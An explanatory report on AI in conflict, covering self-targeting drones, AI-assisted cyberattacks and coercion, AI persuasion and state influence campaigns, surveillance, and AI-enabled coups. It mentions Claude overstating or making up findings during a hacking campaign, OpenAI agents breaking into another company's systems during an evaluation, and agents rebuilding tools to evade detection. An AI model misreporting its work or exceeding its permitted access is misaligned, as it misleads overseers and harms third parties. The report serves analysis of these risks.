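The strongest evidence that a weapon has selected its own target comes from a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a small Molniya drone exploded near a gas station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the Molniya wreckage they examined, investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts say the computer's unencrypted files contained terrain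 images for navigation and code specifying what types of target the drone should attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

The targeting code is the decisive evidence, because a drone that only navigates by pictures would also have a camera and a computer, and could also lack an antenna. The account of what the code does comes from one side in the war. Outsiders have confirmed the hardware. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia identified them. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

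In the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drone to the gas station, where its software was supposed to pick out propane tanks. On the way it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded above people sheltering below. Even if this account is entirely correct, the software did not select those people as targets. The first legal question is why a person sent an explosive drone to a gas station beside an apartment building.

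Ukrainian investigators have linked the same Nvidia module to four Russian weapon families, including a cruise missile and the V2U loitering munition, which has been in combat since February 2025. The shared module doesn't prove that all four select targets, since a missile may need it only to navigate. A Ukrainian specialist interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) says his side learns of a new Russian test system every two or three weeks, but he is reluctant to call the use widespread. He expects Russia to scale up quickly once it has a stable design.

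Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. That conflicts with CSIS's finding, published before the Zaporizhzhia strike, that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets by itself. "Autonomous mode" may mean only that a pilot marked the soldiers and the software finished the attack.

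In its most famous drone operation, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks. It reported hitting 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20. Ukraine also said that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes.

There is less evidence from outside Ukraine and Russia. A UN panel of experts on Libya wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions used there in 2020 could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had killed someone in that mode, and the manufacturer said the drone does not attack without an operator's command. New Scientist reported in 2021 that the Israeli army had used an AI-guided drone swarm in Gaza, but it remained unclear how much control people had over each attack.

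In Sudan, the army flies remotely piloted Iranian and Turkish drones, and it has blamed its paramilitary opponents for the one-way drones that struck Port Sudan in May 2025. Neither kind of attack needs software that selects targets. It is unclear whether any drone in Sudan has used such software because, as Anews observes, public information often doesn't establish how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

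Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances" but not rolled out widely, which fits this record (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The activists want a ban, so they would have good reason to point to mass use if they knew of it.

### Do these weapons make small wars more likely?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons could make war easier to start even if they were fully reliable and killed no more civilians than soldiers would. Leaders lose political support at home when their own soldiers die. If machines take the soldiers' place, a strong state can invade or bomb a weak one with less domestic opposition. The weak state can no longer deter an attacker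 by killing its troops, so it may turn to terrorism or assassination. Rivals of equal strength can risk more small clashes, any of which might escalate. With fewer people on the battlefield, there are also fewer witnesses to war crimes.

The paper's main point is that the number of wars may rise faster than the number of deaths per war falls. Better engineering cannot solve this problem, because better weapons make going to war even less politically damaging.

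Remotely piloted drones offer a test, since they removed the attacker's pilots from danger two decades ago. According to counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and New America, the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, without declaring war or risking a pilot over the country. Its strikes in Somalia began in 2007 and reached record levels under President Trump. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration told Congress that the operation did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits presidential wars, partly because American forces faced so little risk. This legal argument reflects the mechanism the paper describes, although crewed aircraft also took part in the campaign.

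Other evidence points towards restraint. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, citing the deaths it would cause, and said that an American on board would have made a big difference. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Cheap drones may therefore make clashes more frequent but each one less dangerous.

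The record supports a narrower claim than the paper's, that drones have made it easier to start and prolong campaigns of small strikes against opponents who can't hit back. It is harder to show that drones caused those campaigns, because the United States also sent special forces and crewed aircraft against the same groups, and NATO had already fought a 78-day air war over Kosovo in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. The argument is weaker still for a war between equals. Fedorov claims in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* that Ukrainian drones account for about 95 percent of Russian front-line casualties. Russia also uses many drones but has still lost enormous numbers of soldiers, and those losses have not ended the war.

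Remote control already protects pilots, so autonomy would make war politically easier still mainly by replacing infantry, whose deaths voters notice most. Robots have not yet replaced them. Even after famous assaults by robots, Ukrainian units did not consider the ground taken until soldiers stood on it, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026). Fedorov's new venture aims for a successful assault without infantry within twelve months.

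### What an armed group could build

Much of a self-targeting drone is ordinary electronics. Versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249, and one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the V2U also contains an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor and Chinese motors and batteries. Much of the software for recognising objects is free.

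Export controls on advanced chips do little about this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues calculated that the American export-control threshold for processors in 2023 was 48 times the performance of Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module that matches the published requirements of an advanced swarming drone. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track resold ones. The module in the Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, long after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

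A dependable weapon takes more than parts. The 2024 paper predicts that the main limit will be a shortage of good military training images. States also have an advantage in mass production, warhead supply and testing under heavy jamming. But these obstacles matter most to an army that wants to hit the right target. The least discriminate weapons are the easiest to build, because a group content to hit any car or any person could train its model on public photographs.

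Armed groups could get self-targeting drones the same way they got earlier ones, by adapting commercial models or receiving them from states. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, while Iran gave Hezbollah and Yemen's Houthis longer-range aircraft and expertise. A skilled group seems able to improvise a few self-targeting drones, but it would probably need a state sponsor to sustain a campaign for months. The UN human rights office has warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire them.

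### The case for fielding them within limits

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Fedorov calls sending robots and drones to fight "the way to save the lives of our soldiers". In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, he argues that Ukraine must field autonomous weapons first and regulate them afterwards, because Russia will build them anyway. This is a strong argument for a country under invasion, but Russia could make the same argument about Ukraine. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* reports that some Ukrainian commanders resist because they consider talk of a quick move to unmanned combat detached from the reality of the trenches.

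Supporters also expect autonomy to improve accuracy. A drone that recognises its target can be more precise than one that flies to preset coordinates, according to Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*. That is plausible, since a drone with preset coordinates will strike that spot even if the missile launcher has left and a bus has parked there.

Militaries usually try to reduce mistakes by limiting where a weapon may search, for how long and for what. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target in a NATO-backed project in 2026, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Such limits can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military truck. A group of drones would make an average of 0.002 such mistakes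 if it watched a front-line track for an hour while two civilian vehicles passed, but six if it watched a highway for three hours with 2,000 civilian vehicles an hour.

These limits fail in predictable ways. A drone can stay inside its search area only if it can determine its position, which jamming can prevent. An expert told UNN that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops, which is one reason he expects drones to keep human operators for now. Defenders also try to fool the recognition software. Zaporizhzhia has put plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks, and nobody can be sure what a drone will hit instead if its software is fooled. A limit on target type does not keep attacks lawful if the person setting it enters an unlawful type.

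In 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed behaviour-based rules for autonomous weapons. The rules would leave out the Harpy, because its simple tracking is predictable, but would cover a drone that needs a trained model to recognise its targets, even if a pilot confirms each strike. States would agree on tests of how reliably such a system identifies targets, how much worse it performs in unfamiliar terrain and how it behaves under stress. They would also keep monitoring it in service. A voluntary international forum would update the standards, but each government would test its own weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also call for bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on AI systems that command human soldiers, and for a clearer separation between civilian and military research.

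Such tests could expose a model that confuses buses with trucks before it is used on the highway. They would be less useful against a government that wants to attack civilian sites, because its drone could pass them by hitting propane tanks accurately. They also do not address the concern raised in the 2024 paper, because a weapon that performs well makes war politically easier. To address that problem, the earlier paper proposed keeping soldiers on the battlefield alongside the machines, but armies that buy robots to get their soldiers out of danger have little reason to accept this.

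## Does AI make cyberattack a stronger tool of coercion?

Cyber coercion means disrupting another country's computer systems, or threatening to, in order to change what its government does. It lets a government put pressure on another without sending drones or soldiers. For coercion to work, the victim must notice it and believe that the trouble will continue until it gives in. Spying, theft and the covert manipulation of opinion serve other purposes and work best if the victim never notices them.

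In 2022 hackers took Albanian government services offline and left messages condemning the country for sheltering an Iranian opposition group. The FBI blamed the Iranian state. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and let the group stay. Access gained for spying can also be used later to threaten a country. In February 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of lodging themselves in US infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis. China denied the accusation.

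AI makes cyberattacks more coercive only if it helps attackers disrupt services, but most of the public evidence on states' use of AI in cyber operations concerns data theft.

### What the models speed up

Much of an intrusion is slow, skilled work: studying the target's systems, looking for flaws, writing and testing code, and sorting through what turns up. AI agents can do much of this around the clock and against many targets at once. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving such agents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the attackers relied on familiar tactics and weaknesses, but worked faster and hit more organisations. CISA didn't say how many incidents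 there were or name a state behind them.

To stop a pump or cut off electricity, an attacker who has broken into office computers must still reach the equipment that runs the machinery. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey region of Mexico. The attackers used Claude, which identified a link to the control systems as a valuable target and looked for a way in, but the attempt failed. Dragos, the security firm that investigated, found that AI had sped up known techniques but had not invented new ones. Dragos could not identify the attackers.

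### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

The best-known state-linked case is espionage. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The main account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), labels the group GTG-1002, attributes the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence" and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking.

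Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each move from studying a network to attacking it, and decided what data to keep. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, one to four hours of work by the model required two to ten minutes of a person's time. At that ratio, one operator could in theory supervise about two dozen such jobs at once. The actual number was probably lower, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

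Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account of the attack. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of Phobos Group refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites Kevin Beaumont's view that the attackers had invented nothing new. Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces defenders could use to look for the same intruders. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggests that the real aim was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies behind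 them. Anthropic also had to correct its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The 80 to 90 percent figure measures how much of the work the model did, not how hard that work was. If a model runs nine routine checks and a person makes the one decision that matters, the model has done 90 percent of the work. Outsiders have not been able to check the figure against Anthropic's logs. The complaint about novelty matters less for coercion, since an attacker who can easily repeat old techniques may not need new ones. CISA's warning a year later makes it harder to dismiss the case as publicity, because the agency drew on incidents it had handled itself.

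### State-linked cases since mid-2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic attributes one to a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole software for a drone's vision system. When security products detected the group's tools, its AI agents rebuilt them automatically. The report includes technical traces of this group, and Microsoft had independently described one of its methods in July. A second group targeted about 50 organisations and used AI agents to search for unknown flaws in security products. Its members speak Chinese and probably live in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. Some of the material they collected matched the interests of state intelligence, but Anthropic names no sponsor.

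The most disruptive case may have involved no AI. On 26 and 27 July 2026, during the war with Iran, attackers hit the operating equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that no city had asked residents to change how they used drinking water. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) reports that some communities asked people to use less water and others switched to manual operation. American authorities were investigating whether Iran was responsible, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). The security firm Tenable suspected an Iran-linked group because that group had attacked small utilities before. The attackers made no known demand, so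 the attack looks more like retaliation than coercion, even if Iran was behind it.

The National Security Agency and the FBI have since warned of malware that was written with AI's help and attacks industrial controllers in the energy, water and agriculture sectors. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that nobody has identified the attackers.

| Case | Link to a state | Use of AI | Disruption of services |
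|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Anthropic attributes it to Russia | Extensive | None reported |
| Changsha group | No sponsor named | Extensive | None reported |
| Minnesota water systems | Iran suspected, not confirmed | None reported | Some equipment faults and manual operation |
| Malware for industrial controllers | Attackers unknown | Yes, according to US agencies | Agencies warn of it but describe none |

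None of these cases combines a confirmed state attacker, the use of AI and a disrupted service, let alone a demand.

### What the tests measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber skill by the length of the tasks it can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or increasing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold per year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure them well. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

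AISI also builds simulated networks for models to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. The company attack has 32 steps and the industrial one has seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks, according to AISI in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

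These results show that a model can carry out a plan over many steps, but not that it could get past people who are trying to stop it, because the simulated networks are small and undefended and the model starts with access. A national power grid belongs to many companies, with different equipment, alarms and staff who can intervene. A failed attempt also has no consequences in a simulation. A model that succeeds three times in ten has about a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but a real defender may notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out. That is a serious problem for a state that wants to disable one particular power station, but less so for one that would be satisfied with disrupting any ten of a hundred water utilities.

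OpenAI has tested its GPT-6 Astra model on more realistic targets. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed it at the Critical level, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

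This is stronger evidence than results from a simulated office network, but OpenAI was judging its own model, and breaking into a browser is only one part of shutting down a grid. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It had also paused some training after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, though the break-in was an accident rather than state misuse.

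### Why disruption rarely changes policy

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) doubts that AI will make cyberattack a much stronger tool of coercion. He points out that cyberattacks have never disabled an enemy's society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. He expects existing protections to limit AI too, especially air gaps, which separate critical systems from outside networks. But he concedes that cyber conflict is where AGI would most plausibly far outperform people.

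Ukraine's power grid supports his argument. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and crews restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more damage to the grid, and Ukraine has kept fighting. A government that can withstand such bombing is unlikely to surrender over a blackout that engineers can reverse within hours.

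Borghard and Lonergan (2017) argue in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* that the victim has to understand the threat, believe it, and trust that the attacks will stop if it complies. Hackers find these conditions difficult to meet because a specific threat tells the defender where to look. Once the defender has found and closed the way in, the hackers can no longer carry out the threat.

AI may help most with this last problem. If attackers can replace lost access quickly and cheaply, they can reveal some of their access to make a threat credible and still have more in reserve. They could also repeat a disruption for weeks. The Russian group's automatic rebuilding of its tools is a step towards this, although it used them for spying. Anthropic argues that AI cuts the cost of each attack while leaving the potential gains much the same, so targets that used to be too much trouble become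 worth attacking. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also expects a surge in incidents, because attackers can now exploit old, neglected flaws on a much larger scale. Tenable says some small utilities have no air gap and connect their controllers directly to the internet.

But AI could also worsen the problem of trust, which cheaper attacks don't solve. Anthropic finds that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If students and intelligence services use the same tools, a victim can't be sure who is attacking or whether giving in would end the attack. This uncertainty protects the attacker from retaliation but gives the victim less reason to comply.

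The public record may also understate how often cyber coercion works, since a government that gives in to a private threat has little reason to announce it. Even so, AI seems more likely to help attackers win small concessions from poorly defended states, or add to military pressure, than to help them make a determined government give up something vital.

### Who gains first

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and they have the advantage of holding the full code and being able to search it before release. OpenAI plans to give defenders wider access to Astra's cyber functions than the general public will get. AISI notes that defenders already report significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

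But a repair protects only those who install it. A large software company may fix a flaw within days, but a small-town waterworks without security staff may not install the fix for years. The fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Among defenders, large technology companies and well-funded agencies will therefore probably benefit first, while attackers gain an early advantage over organisations that are slow to update.

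The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably from Russia, China and other hostile states, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. But the AI-powered national defence that Britain's signals intelligence agency is building may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

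Governments can also reduce what an attacker gains by breaking in. The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* describes American guidance that operators should prepare to disconnect from outside networks and keep delivering services. If a town can run its pumps by hand for a week, a foreign government has much less to threaten it with, but the utility needs enough staff who still know how to run them that way.

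## How do governments use AI to influence and watch populations?

Governments can try to change what people believe, or collect enough information to find and punish those who object. AI makes both cheaper. There is good evidence that states already use AI to watch people with fewer staff, but much less evidence that they have persuaded many people with it.

### What language models change

A decade ago, a state that wanted to sway foreign voters had to hire people to write posts. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which targeted Americans before the 2016 election, employed hundreds. Its writers made mistakes in English, and each could keep up only a few conversations at once.

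A language model writes fluently in dozens of languages and can rewrite one message for a farmer, a student and a pensioner at almost no extra cost. If an operator gives it a profile of someone, it can pick arguments to suit that person. It can also answer replies, so a fake account can hold a conversation instead of just posting slogans. *Artificial Influence* (2023) adds that a model doesn't get tired, has no reputation to protect, and can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one.

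### How well AI persuades in experiments

The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI model, a human persuader or a non-political control chat. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them.

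| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points beyond the control chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. When the debaters returned after another eight hours of coaching on the AI's methods, AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

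The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true, which would help a propagandist. When more of them were false, participants were barely more likely to feel their partner had made things up.

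The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking either to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

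The study paid its canvassers £140 an hour, a generous rate meant to motivate them, so 14 minutes of their time cost about £33. By a rough estimate, a model's six replies in a conversation, about 1,800 words in total, cost well under a pound at commercial prices.

### How many people state campaigns reached

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese contractor that grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, show what the company hoped to do with AI. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of them, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), and the New York Times reported on them in August 2025. According to The Record, GoLaxy's method was to scrape millions of data points from social media, build psychological profiles and generate content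 to match. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company had profiled more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts, at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American public figures.

A profile of a senator shows that GoLaxy was interested in her, not that anybody contacted her or changed her mind. Lawfare lists operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election, but the first predates today's language models. GoLaxy denied giving technical support for activities in either place. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls GoLaxy, although the researchers say the company has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

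AI companies have better evidence of reach, because they can search the internet for text that their own models wrote. They rate campaigns on the six-point Breakout Scale, where one means the activity stays on a single platform and does not spread. Most of the campaigns they have exposed since late 2025 reached very few people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools. The user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Yet the anti-Takaichi campaign's most-watched YouTube video had four views, and its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had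 108.

Two other Chinese operations, which attacked American data centres and tariffs, got little or no response, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Anthropic shut down a commercial platform linked to an Istanbul company. The platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts and targeted voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, but Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread to real communities.

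Campaigns reached more people when they already had an audience. A user linked to Rybar, a popular Russian war channel, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and different accounts posted six of them. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. ChatGPT wrote both, so the difference almost certainly came from the accounts. Staff of Russian state media used Claude to write copy for outlets such as Sputnik, which have their own readers. Posts by a Russian-run fake think tank got few views, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

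View counts are a poor measure of an operation's effect when the target is a single person. The Chinese user claimed that colleagues had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and had filed thousands of abuse reports to get another critic's account restricted. OpenAI found posts matching the first claim, and the other critic's account was restricted. Such intimidation can work even if nobody else sees it. Other operators aim at a small, powerful audience. Anthropic linked one user with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, who were the intended readers of the user's work. The user had Claude write testimony on Sudan for two supposedly independent witnesses to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that they delivered it.

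The record leaves out campaigns that nobody caught and campaigns run on models that no American company can monitor, such as the open models that Chinese operators already run on their own computers. Investigators also can't easily see private chats, where AI's advantage in conversation would matter most.

### Why success in an experiment need not carry over

Researchers paid people in the experiments to have a conversation, whereas a propagandist has to get their attention. Suppose fake accounts message a million people, one in a hundred replies, and a tenth of those stay for a full conversation. Even if AI moves each of the remaining 1,000 people by 13 points, average opinion among the million shifts by 0.013 points, and most of that fades within months. Platforms may also delete the accounts, and rivals send their own messages. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on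 American campaign contact, such as canvassing and mailings, and estimated its average persuasive effect in general elections at zero.

AI could still matter in a very close election if an operator knew which few thousand voters to approach, or if repeated conversations kept the effect from fading. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test repeated conversations, but they found that AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants they examined, so reaching people is probably a bigger obstacle than persuading them.

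A government that controls the chatbots people already use doesn't have to find an audience, because users start the conversation themselves. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, tested Chinese models for *The party's AI* (2025), which describes how built-in censorship distorts the information these models give. Such a system can shape opinion by leaving things out, which is harder to notice than a fake account.

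### From separate records to one file

Modern surveillance joins records that used to be separate. Software finds a face in camera footage and turns it into a list of numbers. Pictures of the same person produce similar lists, so the software can compare this one with those from identity-card photographs, and a match gives the police a name, a place and a time. Phone networks record which masts each phone connects to, and filtering equipment can log the sites and apps the phone's owner uses. Where people must show identification to buy a SIM card, the police can link these phone records to the face through the person's identity number.

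Until recently, analysts still had to read what surveillance systems collected. A language model can now translate someone's posts, summarise their contacts and rank thousands of people by how much attention they seem to deserve.

Even a low error rate produces many false matches at this scale. If cameras check ten million faces a day against a watchlist and wrongly flag one in 100,000, they will flag 100 innocent people every day. Police have to check each match if they must answer to a court, but they may not if they can detain people on suspicion.

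The best-documented example of AI surveillance is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its police app in 2019 and found that the system combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) has since used procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to trace how the authorities are adding language models to censorship and policing. KION, an American television station, reported on ASPI's research that Chinese companies are also developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor what people write in those languages. Private firms do much of this work, and the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes them as a structural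 part of the state's control of information.

Anthropic found signs that AI is already replacing surveillance staff. A Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An Iranian unit had Claude go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A user who didn't know Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants on Uyghurs in Syria, while Claude translated the replies and drafted messages in the local dialect. These findings rest largely on what users typed, and some users may have exaggerated their results.

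Some statistical evidence suggests that surveillance suppresses protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more face recognition after unrest, and that places with more of it then had fewer protests in conditions that would normally encourage them, such as good weather. The authorities may have added police at the same time, so face recognition might not explain the whole reduction.

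### Who sells it, and who can now build it

In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies supplied it to 32. His count covers sales, and many buyers wanted the technology to manage traffic or investigate ordinary crime.

A later leak shows that Geedge Networks sells a more intrusive product, a commercial version of the Great Firewall, which China uses to filter the internet. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the leaked files contain evidence of a monitoring system that combines internet traffic with location data. Researchers who examined the leak in 2025 identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers.

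Governments may soon need to import fewer surveillance products. Anthropic found that a single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a platform for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. Export controls on finished surveillance products do little to stop a government that can have the software written domestically, although it still needs access to the phone companies' equipment.

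### The dispute in democracies

Democracies use much of the same technology. London's Metropolitan Police credited live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and reported ten false alerts from about three million scanned faces. Supporters see this as ordinary policing with a better way to recognize faces. Civil liberties groups' main objection is that even a perfectly accurate system can record everyone who attends a protest.

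In the United States, the argument is more about data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Officials who defend the practice say that anyone can buy this data, but a buyer without AI could examine only a small part of it. Language models remove that limit without any change in the law, which is one reason AI companies and the Pentagon dispute contract terms on domestic surveillance.

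The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, argues that definitions of AI safety should include protecting people from government abuse, and presents China as a warning to democracies. The comparison has limits, since courts, newspapers and elections can stop a programme much more easily in London than in Xinjiang. But a database can remain in use after the government that built it leaves office, and a later government may have less respect for courts, the press and elections.

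### Ruling with fewer helpers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

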